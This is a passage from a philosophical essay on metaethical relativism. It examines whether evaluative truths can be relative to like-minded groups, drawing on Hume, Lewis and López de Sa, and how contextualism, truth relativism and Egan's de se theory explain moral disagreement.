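Lenman follows Gibbard in thinking that expressivists should claim only a modest kind of objectivity. They can say that killing children for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, but they shouldn't say that our moral judgements detect facts independent of us. If they did, they, like realists, would have to answer Street's question about why evolution would have led us to those facts.

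Lenman then considers the Others, intelligent beings in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs are alien and perhaps horrible, and with whom we disagree fundamentally. He sees no point in saying that they are wrong, and describes them as "just very different". If we find their behaviour horrible, he thinks our reaction is more like horror at cancer or an earthquake than like moral disapproval.

This makes Lenman something like a relativist about distant aliens. It also seems to conflict with his 1999 claim that people could condemn torture everywhere, even in imaginary worlds where nobody minds it. If the Others tortured their prisoners for fun, many people would want to say that it was wrong, however far away it was. An expressivist can say so, because people can disapprove of things that happen in other galaxies. Lenman doubts only that saying so has any point, since he thinks moral discussion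 is for people who have to live together. He thinks a fundamental disagreement within a community would be a political tragedy, and that believing in moral facts would do little to help.

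## Making evaluative truths relative to like-minded groups

A relativist who says that Ann and Cara are both right about the robber has to say what their judgements are true relative to. One answer is a like-minded group, a set of evaluators who would agree, exactly or nearly, once idealised. The proposal is:

x is good for group G if and only if the members of G would favour x under ideal conditions.

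On this view, asking whether something is good without having any group in mind is like asking whether George is tall without comparing him with anyone. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, an example from Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*

On the proposal, something is "good for G" if the members of group G would favour it, even if it would make them worse off. This differs from the everyday sense, in which insulin is good for diabetics because it benefits them. If the members of a rich group would favour giving most of their money to famine relief, then giving it away is good for that group, though it would leave them poorer.

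The proposal also allows whole groups, such as the villagers who burn witches, to be wrong about what is good for them.

Sobel objected that, if value depended on agreement among actual humans, people could make themselves right by killing dissenters. Making value relative to like-minded groups removes this problem. Letting the robber off is already good relative to Ann's group, so Ann's friends would gain nothing by killing Cara.

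### Hume's blameless differences

Hume comes close to the proposal in "Of the Standard of Taste" (reproduced by Hume Texts Online). He notes that a young reader may love Ovid and an older one Tacitus, and that some people like a concise style and others an ornate one. He calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and expects them to remain even among true judges, the critics whose joint verdict sets the standard of taste.

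Hume says there is no standard for deciding between a young reader's preference for Ovid and a middle-aged reader's preference for Tacitus. This is closer to Baker and Robson's view that claims about which of them is better are neither true nor false than it is to relativism. A relativist gives each blameless preference its own standard, so that Ovid is the best writer for the young and Tacitus for the middle-aged. Hume also thought that blameless differences mostly affect how much people admire a work and leave the main boundaries between beauty and ugliness in place. If he was right, the relativist's groups would still agree about a great deal.

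Under ideal conditions, temperament might divide critics into like-minded groups more than nationality does, and a critic might move from one group to another as he aged. Hume thought a critic could overcome many differences of nationality and period. Someone judging an old speech has to imagine himself in the position of its first audience, and an educated reader can get used to stories in which princesses fetch water from the spring. But Hume thought it futile to try to shed one's own temperament and take on someone else's.

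According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, some scholars think Hume's true judges are perfect critics who never disagree, while others emphasise the passages in which even the best critics differ. Evaluative truths would need to be relative to groups only if true judges can differ. In that case, Hume has to distinguish blameless differences from prejudices, and so does anyone who wants to sort critics into groups. For example, someone who dislikes all foreign music may belong to a group with its own standard, or may not have listened to enough of it.

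Hume did not extend this tolerance to morality. He excused old pictures for their ruffs and farthingales, but he thought the inhumanity of some of Homer's heroes was a real defect in the poetry, even if the poet could be excused for sharing the manners of his age. He also thought that people who are confident of their moral standard rightly refuse to set it aside for any writer. Hume therefore gives relativists a precedent for making the merits of Ovid and Tacitus relative to different readers, but not for doing the same with moral judgments about robbers. Relativists still have to explain why a disagreement about punishment is as innocent as a disagreement about poetry.

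### From Brandt's "I" to Lewis's "we"

Brandt applied the idea to morality in *Hopi Ethics*, where he suggested that "It would be wrong to do X" means that if I were normal, impartial and fully informed, I would feel obligated not to do X. Harman quotes this definition and notes that Brandt later abandoned it. Because the definition contains the word "I", which Firth had avoided, the truth of a moral claim depends on who makes it. Moral truth is relative to groups only indirectly, since everyone whose idealised self would feel the same obligation can truly make the same claim.

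This kind of relativism doesn't exempt anyone from criticism. Harman points out that someone who accepts Brandt's definition may find that her idealised self would apply the same basic principles to everybody. For example, Ann's idealised self might feel that nobody should ever torture people for fun. Ann can then truly say that Caligula acts wrongly, even if Caligula's idealised self would not feel the same way.

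In *Aesthetic Value* (1995), Alan Goldman argued that ideal critics with different tastes can disagree, and that someone who calls a work of art good is claiming, roughly, that ideal critics who share her taste would respond well to it. This fits the way people use reviews. If Ann and a film critic have liked the same thrillers for years, Ann can learn from the critic's review whether a new thriller is likely to be good by her standard. The critic can also correct her, for example by pointing out a clue she missed.

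But it matters whether the critics share Ann's present taste or the taste she would have under ideal conditions. Two people who love the same songs today might both study music for ten years, after which one loves opera and the other can't bear it. Critics chosen by Ann's present taste may therefore have little in common with the person she would become, but if the theorist chooses them by her idealised taste, Ann may have no idea which critics to trust.

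Lewis defined value by what "we" would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, in which a person imagines the thing in question as fully as possible. By valuing something, he meant desiring to desire it. In *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, López de Sa (2006) says that he loved smoking and often wanted a cigarette but wanted to be rid of that desire, so he didn't value smoking in Lewis's sense.

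Marques (2019), in *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law*, quotes Lewis on who "we" are. When Lewis calls something a value, he means that all mankind are disposed to value it, or at least everyone alive now, or everyone except perhaps some peculiar people on distant islands, or at least he and the person he is talking to, or at least he himself. He describes his commitment as "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise". Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, says that in the limit case a person talking about value may be speaking only for himself.

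Lewis's theory therefore doesn't depend on a prediction about convergence. If everyone would agree, there is one set of values for all mankind. If not, Lewis can make values relative to a smaller, like-minded group.

His list leaves it unclear which smaller group that should be. Suppose Ann calls mercy a value, and a third of mankind turn out not to be disposed to value it. She can make a weaker claim about the other two thirds, her friends, or herself, but nothing in the list determines which of these claims she was making when she called mercy a value. The list also narrows from mankind to the people nearby, but people who live closer to Ann may not be more likely to agree with her. Cara could live next door to Ann, while the people most like Ann live on one of the distant islands. To find a group that agrees with her, Ann would have to select its members by their agreement instead of by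 where they live.

Lewis's groups could also be too large to settle the question about the robber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* explains that different goods may need different conditions of full imaginative acquaintance, and that it may be impossible to imagine several properly at once. Lewis therefore asks about values one at a time. López de Sa tends to agree that the question of how to balance conflicting values should come later. Ann and Cara might both value mercy and people getting what they deserve, and so belong to the same "we" for each value, but still disagree about the robber because they weigh the two values differently. A group whose members also agreed about the weights would probably be much smaller.

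### Persons, societies and the like-minded

Street doesn't need to make evaluative truths relative to groups, because on her theory Ann's reasons depend only on Ann's own judgements. If Ben's judgements are just like Ann's, he has similar reasons, but Ann's reasons don't depend on his agreement.

Harman's relativism is more social. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he argued that a morality rests on an implicit agreement, in which people intend to behave in certain ways on the understanding that others intend to as well. These people needn't be like-minded, since they may have reached the agreement by a kind of bargaining despite wanting very different things. Harman used this to explain why people usually think it worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. Rich and poor alike benefit from a rule against harming one another, but the rich would lose by a strong duty to help the poor.

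David Wong also relativises morality to societies, but with more limits. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argued that more than one morality can be true, but that human nature and the need for people to cooperate rule out many others. For example, one community might put family and other relationships first, as Confucians do, while another gives priority to individual rights, and both moralities could be adequate.

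The members of a like-minded group need not cooperate or even know of one another. A farmer in Peru and a dentist in Oslo belong to the same group if they would agree under ideal conditions, and twins who share a house may belong to different groups.

### If members have to agree exactly

Exact agreement sorts people neatly. Anyone who agrees with Ann about everything also agrees about everything with anyone else who does. Each evaluator therefore belongs to one group and no more, just as each person has one birthday. (An evaluator with several idealised selves would be an exception.)

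But the groups might be tiny. Suppose there were only ten evaluative questions, each with the answer yes or no. There would then be 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, and so up to 1,024 groups. With thirty-three questions there would be about 8.6 billion possible sets, more than the number of people alive, so every person could be in a group of one.

These figures count possible groups, and there may be far fewer actual ones. If everybody agreed about seven of the ten questions, only eight sets of answers would be left. A person's answers to different questions also tend to be related, since someone who wants mercy for robbers will probably want it for thieves. Parfit would expect almost everyone to give much the same answers.

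But many evaluative questions, including most of Moorhouse and MacAskill's free parameters, don't have yes-or-no answers. A judge has to decide how many years a robber should spend in prison, and a government has to decide how much liberty to give up for safety. When answers can differ by small amounts, exact agreement is even less likely.

The theorist also has to decide what counts as the same answer. Nolan describes two letters of 1991 in which Lewis distinguished pursuing a value from promoting it. If Ann and Ben both pursue courage, each tries to be courageous, whereas if they both promote it, each tries to make the world contain more courage. Two ruthless people who each pursue their own power have desires with the same *de se* content. If the theorist counts that as giving the same answer, they are perfectly like-minded even as they try to destroy each other. If the theorist instead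 asks which of the two should have the power, they belong to different groups.

Groups whose members would agree exactly are redundant, whatever their size. If everyone in Ann's group would agree with her about everything, then what is good for the group is just what Ann herself would favour. The theorist could define value by the idealised responses of individuals instead and get the same truths. Mentioning the group adds only that other people are in Ann's position, which doesn't make value any less dependent on what one person is like.

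### If near agreement is enough

Larger groups are possible if members can disagree about a few things. But near agreement doesn't sort people neatly. Here is an invented example with ten questions and three evaluators:

| Question | Ella | Finn | Gita |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 to 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ella and Finn agree on nine questions, and so do Finn and Gita, but Ella and Gita agree on only eight. If any two members of a group must agree on at least nine, Finn belongs to one group with Ella and another with Gita, but all three can't belong to the same group.

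Suppose that question 2 is whether a certain act is good, and that an act is good for a group only if all its members would favour it. Then the act is good for the group containing Finn and Ella but not for the group containing Finn and Gita, so there is no single answer to whether it is good for "Finn's group".

The theorist might lower the threshold to eight so that all three fit into one group, but a fourth person could then cause the same problem. Or she could put people in the same group whenever a chain of near agreement connects them, but then two people who agree about nothing could belong to the same like-minded group. For example, in a row of eleven people, the first might answer yes to all ten questions, and each of the others might give the same answers as the person before, except that one more yes becomes a no. Any two neighbours would agree about nine questions, so all eleven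 people would be in one group, even though the last person would answer no to everything.

Goldman's critics suggest instead building a group around each person. Finn's group would contain everyone who agrees with him about at least nine questions, including both Ella and Gita. Ella's group would contain Finn but not Gita. Everybody would then have a group, and nobody would have to belong to two competing ones. But each person, or at least each set of answers, would have a different group, so this is close to relativising value to individuals again.

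It isn't quite the same, because Finn's own group might disagree with him. Suppose a hundred people would agree with him about everything except question 3. If the majority decides what is good for a group, he is wrong about question 3 by the standard of the people most like him. This correction would be welcome if he had overlooked something, but Finn is supposed to be fully informed and free of errors already, so it is hard to see what mistake he has made beyond disagreeing with the majority.

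### Majorities that contradict themselves

A loose group needs a way to reach a verdict when its members differ. Requiring unanimity leaves some questions unsettled, as it did for Ella, Finn and Gita. Majority rule settles most of them, but majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as Condorcet found. Majority verdicts on simple yes-or-no questions can also contradict one another.

Suppose one man insults another, who hits him. Ann thinks that both men did wrong. Cara thinks the insult was wrong but the blow was a proper response to it. Ben thinks the insult was harmless banter and only the blow was wrong. Let p be the claim that the insult was wrong and q the claim that the blow was wrong:

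| | p: the insult was wrong | q: the blow was wrong | p and q: both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three members is consistent. But by majority verdict, it is true for the group that the insult was wrong, true that the blow was wrong, and false that both were wrong. These verdicts can't all be correct, even relative to one group.

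The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts with several judges. Changing the voting rule won't solve it in general, because Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, no rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee complete and consistent verdicts whatever the members think.

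The theorist could let the group vote only on p and q and infer the conclusion from the results. It would then be true for the group that both men did wrong, although two of its three members would reject that claim under ideal conditions. This is awkward for a theory on which things are good or bad for a group because of how its members would respond. The theorist would also need a reason to start with p and q. If the group voted first on whether both men did wrong, the answer would be no, and at least one of the verdicts on p and q would have to change.

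A loose group avoids this problem if its members disagree only about a few unconnected questions, since its majority verdicts will then be consistent. But moral questions are often connected, because people defend their judgements about particular cases by appealing to general principles.

### Choosing the members in advance

So far, each group consists by definition of people who would agree completely once idealised. Its members will therefore agree whatever reason and human nature are like, because the definition excludes anyone who wouldn't. Their agreement is no sign that their values are sound, since Caligula and his most devoted admirers might agree just as completely.

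The definition leaves open how many like-minded groups there are and how large they would be. If Parfit was right, one group would include nearly everybody, and Lewis could still speak for all of mankind. If Hubin was right, there may be a great many groups. But members of a like-minded group converge by definition, so their convergence should not reassure someone who doubted that people in general would converge.

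The theorist could choose groups by something other than agreement, such as nationality, religion or a shared history. Their members might then not agree. As Moody-Adams pointed out, members of any society argue with one another, and nobody knows whether white southerners, for instance, would all agree about insults after ideal reflection.

The law is an example of disagreement inside a well-defined group. Legal positivists think that what the law is in a place depends on social facts, such as which rules its officials accept. Marques describes *Riggs v. Palmer*, a case Ronald Dworkin used against this view. Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will, and New York's statute on wills did not explicitly mention heirs who murder. Judge Gray thought the court should apply the statute literally and let Palmer inherit, while Judge Earl thought the legislators could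 not have intended murderers to profit from their crimes. The judges sat on the same court and had the same facts, but they disagreed about how to determine what the law was. Dworkin concluded that the law can't simply be whatever the officials accept.

The judges were not ideal evaluators, and more reflection might have led them to agree. But someone who relativises value to New York judges, or to any other group chosen in advance, can't assume that it would. If the judges would still disagree, the original problem recurs within the group.

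One response is to divide the group until nobody in it disagrees, for example by separating literal-minded judges from judges who look to the legislators' intentions. But then agreement decides who belongs after all. Another response is to keep the whole group and count as good for it only what all its members would favour. This gives consistent verdicts, and agreement within the group becomes something we discover. But it gives no verdict about anything the members dispute. If Ann and Cara live in the same town, neither "the robber should go free" nor "the robber should go to prison" will be true for the town, even though disagreements like theirs were the reason for introducing groups.

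The theorist therefore has to choose between groups whose agreement is trivial and groups whose members may not agree. This choice is less of a problem for someone who mainly wants to describe what different people value than for someone who hoped that a group's agreement would give its values some standing that one person's values lack.

### A different group for each question

A person can belong to different groups for different purposes. Ann could belong with Ben when judging robbers and with Cara when tasting fish soup. Art critics already specialise like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume holds that different objects can have different kinds of beauty, so a good judge of epic poetry isn't necessarily a good judge of architecture.

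López de Sa builds this idea into Lewis's theory. In his version, "we" are the people disposed to value exactly as the speaker does on the particular issue. A single yes-or-no question divides evaluators, apart from any who are undecided, into only two groups, each of which would be unanimous and could contain billions of people. Ten questions taken together could divide them into 1,024 groups.

Members of a like-minded group are unanimous by definition, so the speaker's own response always determines whether an evaluative claim is true. López de Sa accepts this. He describes something that he is disposed to value and adds that "hence" we are too. Replacing "we" with "I" would not affect whether his claim is true. Any advantage of saying "we" would have to come from its effect on the conversation.

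López de Sa's group consists of whoever agrees with the speaker, so its membership would change if the speaker were different. He imagines that he approves, on reflection, of a lie his friend Santi told him, which makes the lie good on his view. If he had been stricter about lying, "we" would have been stricter people, and the same lie would not have been good. He finds this as natural as saying that *The Simpsons* would not be funny if our sense of humour were completely different. Lewis, by contrast, denied that his own theory quite implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admitted that "it comes too close for comfort".

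A theorist can avoid the implication by referring to people's responses as they actually are. Torture would then still be bad in a world where everyone had come to enjoy it, because we, as we actually are, would not favour it even there. This makes moral judgements more stable, and it works whether the group is fixed or varies with the question.

Making evaluative truths relative to separate groups also makes it harder to argue from one evaluative claim to another. If it is noon in Lisbon and a bank in Tokyo closes at noon, it doesn't follow that the bank is closing now. An argument about values can fail in the same way if its premises are true for different groups.

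In the example of the insult and the blow, Ann and Cara both think the insult was wrong, so it is wrong for the two of them. Ann and Ben both think the blow was wrong, so it is wrong for those two. Ann accepts both premises, so she can conclude that both men did wrong. But Ben and Cara each accept only one premise, and both reject the conclusion. If Ann said that "we" have shown that both men did wrong, she would be speaking only for herself.

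To argue on behalf of a group, Ann has to keep the same group throughout, and its members have to agree about every premise she uses. Long arguments would therefore need people who agree about many things. If each of ten premises divided the remaining evaluators in half, a group of a thousand would shrink to about one person.

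## Whether members of different groups can disagree

Suppose Ann and Cara belong to different like-minded groups. Ann says it would be good to let the robber off, and Cara says it would not. If "good" means good for the speaker's group, both are right, and Cara could accept everything Ann said without changing her mind about the robber. Sturgeon complains that relativists who count both sides as right leave them with nothing to disagree about.

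A relativist would like to show that Ann and Cara's disagreement is faultless, like Mary and Jane's over the two symphonies. According to *Relativism, Assertion and Disagreement in Matters of Taste* (Buekens 2009), this requires both to speak truly without misunderstanding each other. But if both speak truly, it is natural to suspect that Cara isn't denying what Ann asserted.

### The comparison with "I live in Colorado"

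Contextualists think that speakers with different standards state different things when they say "this is good". Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, uses a comparison to show why this makes disagreement hard to explain. If Alastair says "I live in Colorado" and Dreier says "I do not live in Colorado", they don't disagree, although one sentence is the negation of the other. The word "I" has the same meaning for both, because it always refers to whoever is speaking, but it refers to a different person each time. For a contextualist, "good" also has one meaning but refers to one property when Ann uses it and another when Cara does.

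One advantage of contextualism is that it explains why moral judgements tend to motivate the people who make them, since Ann calls good only what she thinks she would favour. Another is that it requires no special moral facts. Ann's claim about the robber states an ordinary fact about how some people would respond, just as "It rained yesterday" states one about the weather on a certain date.

But words like "I" and "here" work differently from "good" when people report a dispute. Dreier imagines phoning his wife to ask where a tax form is. She is sure it isn't where she is, so he concludes that it must be where he is. He can't sum this up by saying "I think it's here but she thinks it isn't here", whereas Ann can naturally say "I think it would be good to let him off, but Cara thinks it wouldn't".

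Two people searching different rooms for their keys can disagree about whether the keys are "here" if both use "here" to mean the house. Ann and Cara might similarly use "good" to mean good for a group that includes them both. But if something is good for a group only when all its members would favour it, then Ann's claim is false, and Cara is right, simply because Cara would not favour letting him off.

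### Repairs to contextualism

López de Sa's repair is that evaluative words carry a presupposition. Someone who says that Cara has stopped smoking takes for granted that she used to smoke. Similarly, when Ann calls something good, she takes for granted that she and her listeners are alike in the relevant way. If Ann and Cara were alike, at most one of them could be right about the robber. They aren't alike, so the presupposition is false and the conversation is defective. They still seem to disagree because they *would* be disagreeing if the presupposition were true.

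In *Disagreeing in context*, Marques (2015) tests this explanation on the word "rich". Mary wins a million dollars. Didi calls her rich, but Naomi, who has a higher standard, says she isn't. Once Didi and Naomi realise that their standards differ, they no longer seem to disagree, although they would disagree if they shared a standard. But two excellent cooks who differ over whether cow's tongue is disgusting or delicious still seem to disagree after they learn that their tastes differ. The failed presupposition therefore can't be the whole explanation.

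*Disagreement about taste* (2014), which defends a form of contextualism, considers whether this lingering impression of disagreement is like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equally long lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. But it grants that the impression doesn't fully disappear or become an idle illusion. It certainly wouldn't for Ann and Cara, because the judge still has to decide what to do with the robber.

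Tim Sundell suggests that some of these disputes are about which standard to use. In an example that Marques adapts, Naomi visits Athens and asks what counts as rich there, and Didi answers that Mary is rich. Didi is telling her about the local standard rather than about Mary's wealth, and someone else could reject that standard by saying that Mary isn't rich. Ann and Cara might likewise be arguing about what "good" should mean in their conversation. This makes sense if they are drafting sentencing guidelines together. But Marques points out that Sundell's suggestion doesn't explain why people want their own standard to prevail, and that people can seem to disagree without talking to each other. For example, Ann can disagree with a judge who died two centuries ago, even though the two can't negotiate over how to use a word.

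A contextualist can also borrow from expressivists the idea that people disagree when their attitudes clash. In Charles Stevenson's example, two friends are planning an evening together, and one wants to go to the cinema while the other wants to go to a symphony. Their attitudes clash because they can't both get what they want, and the same is true of Ann and Cara.

This works less well for cow's tongue, because one cook can eat it while the other doesn't. A difference in attitudes isn't enough for a conflict. As Marques says, two women who are attracted to two different brothers have nothing to quarrel about.

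Dreier raises a further difficulty for expressivists. Suppose Ben comes to think that the judge may either imprison the robber or let him off. Ben now disagrees with Cara if she thinks the judge *must* imprison him. But Ben doesn't plan or want the robber to go free, so he has no attitude that obviously clashes with hers. He isn't undecided either, since he has a definite view about what is permissible. It would be circular to explain their disagreement by saying that his attitude is one of disagreeing with hers.

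Marques thinks that evaluative attitudes are often about what *we* should want. Following Lewis, she takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it. When two cooks disagree about cow's tongue, one wants them both to want it and the other wants them both not to, so their desires can't both be satisfied. She conjectures that humans evolved to care about sharing such attitudes because it helped them coordinate and form alliances.

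Whether two people's desires conflict, however, depends on who "we" are. Marques suggests that the word may refer to people sufficiently like the speaker. If Ann wants people like herself to want mercy, and Cara wants people like herself to want punishment, both can be satisfied. Their desires conflict only if "we" includes people who have to share a court or a town whether or not they are alike. A theorist who uses shared attitudes to explain disagreement therefore needs a group that is not defined as people who would agree.

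### Calling another group's claim false

Even if clashing attitudes explain why Ann opposes Cara, they don't explain why she would call Cara's claim *false*. Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, discuss this problem using Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to report Jim, a runaway slave. If the moral standard Huck accepts requires him to report Jim, his belief would be true on a contextualist theory, but readers naturally call it false. They also say that Huck *believed* he ought to report Jim, but not that he *knew* it.

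Björnsson and Finlay answer that readers care about how people treat runaway slaves and have little interest in what follows from Huck's standard. Readers therefore assess the claim that Huck's words would have expressed if he had been speaking relative to the readers' own standard. An anthropologist with different interests might say that Huck knew he ought to report Jim but that his humanity kept him from doing it.

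They support this answer with a case that has nothing to do with conflicting moral standards. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, A or B, and the water is rising. A rescuer can block one shaft. If he blocks the right one, all ten will live, and if he blocks the wrong one, all ten will die. If he blocks neither, nine will live. He thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, so blocking one would save an average of

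0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 miners.

A man who doesn't know which of two shafts the miners are in sensibly concludes that he ought to block neither. Then a physicist who knows that they are in shaft A arrives and tells him that he ought to block it.

The physicist needn't think that the rescuer misjudged his evidence. She rejects his conclusion because she wants to save all the miners and has better information. But if she had never come and the rescuer had saved nine, people at a later inquiry who knew where the miners had been might still say that he was right to block neither shaft. Which claim people assess seems to depend on whether they are deciding what to do or judging somebody's decision. Björnsson and Finlay think that moral standards work similarly, though Ann and Cara, unlike the rescuer and the physicist, don't want the same thing.

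This is a good explanation of why Ann would ignore what is true by Cara's standard. But it oddly implies that when Ann says "That's false", she is commenting on a claim that Cara didn't make, and she may know that the claim Cara did make is true. Björnsson and Finlay accept this, and deny that the ordinary use of "true" and "false" always tracks the truth of exactly what someone said.

### Truth that varies with the assessor

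Truth relativists avoid this consequence by saying that Cara denies the same claim that Ann asserts, but that the claim's truth varies with the standards of whoever assesses it. Max Kölbel's example is a dispute between Kant and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart over whether it is wrong to punish an innocent person to prevent great public harm. They disagree about a single claim, which may be true relative to Kant's perspective and false relative to Smart's.

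John MacFarlane points out that philosophers already allow truth to vary in some ways. Some think, for example, that the claim that Joe is sitting can be true at two o'clock and false at three. A truth relativist adds standards of taste or morality to the things that truth can depend on, so one claim could be true for Kant and false for Smart, strange as that may seem.

Some notation helps show how truth relativism differs from contextualism. Let L be the claim that it would be good to let the robber off, without specifying whose standard applies. Let L(Ann) be the claim that it would be good by Ann's standard, and L(Cara) the claim that it would be good by Cara's. L(Ann) is true and L(Cara) is false. According to contextualism, Ann asserts L(Ann) and Cara denies L(Cara), so they are both right, but about different claims. According to truth relativism, Ann asserts L and Cara denies L, and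 we can say which of them is right only relative to a standard.

*Talking with Vultures* (Wright 2017) describes this as a theory about how language works rather than speculative metaphysics. Philosophers have applied it to taste, knowledge, probability and the future, among other subjects. MacFarlane states it partly as rules for speakers. In Egan's summary, Ann should assert L only if it is true by the standard she has when she speaks. If her standard later changes and L is false by the new one, she should retract her assertion, even though she was right to make it.

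According to *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value* (2021), MacFarlane's main evidence for relativism about claims of knowledge and possibility is that people take them back. For example, a detective who says that the butler might be guilty and then learns that he has an alibi may well withdraw her claim, even though it fitted what she knew when she made it. On a contextualist theory, she would have no need to withdraw it, because she said only that her evidence at the time left his guilt open.

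This evidence is harder to use for values. Suppose Ann learns more about the robbery and decides that the robber should go to prison. She will probably say that she was wrong before. But a contextualist who defines value by ideal responses can explain this too, since Ann was wrong about what she would favour if fully informed. The two theories differ only when someone's idealised response changes, as when Hume's reader prefers Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume thought such a change innocent, and it isn't obvious that the older reader should retract his earlier judgement.

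Truth relativism also makes disagreement faultless only in a limited sense. Ann and Cara both followed the rules in saying what they did, but what each said is false by the other's standard. No single standard makes both claims true, so the theory doesn't quite satisfy Buekens's conditions.

### Why another standard should matter

Truth relativists give Ann and Cara a single claim to accept or reject, but this doesn't guarantee that they disagree. In an example from MacFarlane, himself a relativist, one person accepts at two o'clock that Joe is sitting and another rejects this at three, but they may just be talking about different times. Ragnar Francén makes the same objection to Kölbel. Kant and Smart could agree that punishing the innocent man is wrong from Kant's perspective and not wrong from Smart's, and it is hard to see what they would still disagree about.

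MacFarlane therefore adds that two people disagree only if they can't both be accurate when assessed by the same standard. This rules out the case of Joe as a disagreement, because each person's accuracy depends on when that person was speaking. He also says that in conversation, Cara may challenge Ann's claim if it is false by Cara's standard, and Ann answers the challenge by showing that the claim is true by Ann's own standard.

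Dreier thinks that people could follow such rules without disagreeing about anything. He imagines a sentence, "It is throbby in here", which people are allowed to assert whenever they have a headache. He asserts it, and a companion who feels fine challenges him. He meets the challenge by holding his head and reaching for the ibuprofen. Both have followed the rules, but both know that he has a headache and his companion doesn't.

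MacFarlane answers that arguments about taste or value serve to bring people's attitudes closer together, which people have a reason to do because they find controversy uncomfortable. Dreier replies that this gets the explanation backwards, because Ann will feel challenged by Cara only if she already thinks that Cara's view conflicts with her own. The rules don't explain why she should think so, or why she should care that her claim is false by a standard she doesn't share.

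Dreier also shows that the theories have almost the same formal structure. Contextualists, truth relativists and expressivists such as Gibbard can all represent the meaning of "It would be good to let the robber off" as something that becomes an ordinary factual claim once we supply a standard or a plan. They disagree about whether this meaning is also what the speaker asserts and believes. Whichever view they take, they still have to explain what makes one person's state of mind conflict with another's.

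### Egan's self-ascribed values

Egan developed his theory in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* for dispositional theorists such as Lewis, who face two dangers if people's responses differ. If something must draw the right response from everybody to be a value, perhaps nothing is a value, as an error theory holds. If it must draw that response only from a smaller group, things are values only for particular people or groups, and nothing is simply a value.

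Egan's solution uses Lewis's account of *de se* belief, which is belief about oneself as oneself. Jabbari, Javadi and Legenhausen (2022) illustrate it in *Relativism of Values and De Se Attitudes* with an example about two hunters. Hossein sees a bear coming up behind Ali and shouts a warning. Both men then believe that there is a bear behind Ali, but Ali runs away and Hossein reaches for his gun. Ali also has a belief that he would express by saying "There is a bear behind *me*". He could know every impersonal fact about the forest, including that there was a bear behind Ali, and still not run if he didn't realise that he was Ali.

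Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. If Ali believes that a bear is behind him, he ascribes to himself the property of having a bear behind him. Beliefs about the wider world also fit this account, since someone who believes that the earth has one moon ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it does. Dreier compares the difference between beliefs about the world and beliefs about one's own place in it to the difference between an ordinary map and one with an arrow saying "You are here".

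According to Egan, a person who judges that something is valuable ascribes to herself the property of being disposed to desire to desire it. On a version of this view that adds ideal conditions, when Ann judges that it would be good to let the robber off, she ascribes to herself the property of being disposed, under those conditions, to desire to desire that he go free. Her judgement is true if she has that property. If Cara made the same judgement, she would ascribe the same property to *herself*, but she would be wrong because she doesn't have it.

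This avoids both dangers. Ann can be right even if not everyone shares her disposition, so the theory doesn't become an error theory. And everyone who calls letting him off good ascribes the same property to themselves, so "good" doesn't change its meaning from one group to another. But the theory gives up the idea that value is part of what the world is like. Ann's judgement is true because of something about Ann. A complete impersonal description of the world would be the same for Ann and Cara, so it couldn't by itself make the judgement true for one and false for the other.

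Egan thinks his theory also avoids a problem for contextualists. On some contextualist theories, when Ann says "Letting him off would be good", she states the same fact as a psychologist who reports that Ann is disposed to value his release. But Ann is making an evaluation and the psychologist isn't. On Egan's theory, the psychologist can believe that Ann has the disposition without ascribing it to himself. Jabbari and colleagues argue that Egan's theory faces the criticisms he makes of contextualism, and that any reply he finds would also be available to contextualists.

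To explain arguments about value, Egan adds Robert Stalnaker's theory of assertion, on which to assert something is to propose that everyone in the conversation accept it. If the content is a property, accepting it means ascribing that property to oneself. For example, Egan says that someone who sincerely accepts "Vegemite is tasty" must take herself to be disposed to enjoy the taste of Vegemite. If Ann tells Cara that it would be good to let the robber off, Ann ascribes a disposition to herself and invites Cara to self-ascribe it too. Both can be right to accept Ann's claim only if they share that disposition.

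This gives people who might be alike a good reason to argue. Neither Ann nor Cara is in ideal conditions, so each may be mistaken about what she would favour in them. If they have similar dispositions, evidence of how Ann would respond is also evidence of how Cara would. Cara might describe what the robbery did to the shopkeeper, and Ann might realise she had never properly imagined it. As long as they assume they are alike, they can also assume that at least one of them is wrong.

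### When the disputants know they differ

Suppose that Ann and Cara somehow find out that they belong to different groups. Ann would favour letting the robber off however much she reflected, and Cara would not. If Ann still asserts that it would be good to let him off, she is inviting Cara to ascribe to herself a property that they both know Cara lacks. This is like Ali explaining where the bear was and then asking Hossein to believe that it was behind *him*.

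Dreier makes a similar objection using one of Egan's own examples. If Egan is in Canberra and someone else is in Boston, both should agree that Sydney is near Egan, but they shouldn't agree about whether Sydney is nearby. One accepts the *de se* content that the other rejects. But they don't disagree, because they have nothing left to dispute once they know where they both are. Ann and Cara also seem to have nothing left to dispute about what is good once they know how they would both respond.

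Egan could reply that values are different from locations because people can influence one another's values by talking. But Ann and Cara belong to different groups because they would still differ after hearing every good argument. More information might correct Cara if she were mistaken about what she would favour, but she isn't. To persuade her, Ann would have to change the dispositions that guide Cara's reflection. A new experience or a charismatic friend might do that, but it wouldn't show that Cara had been wrong.

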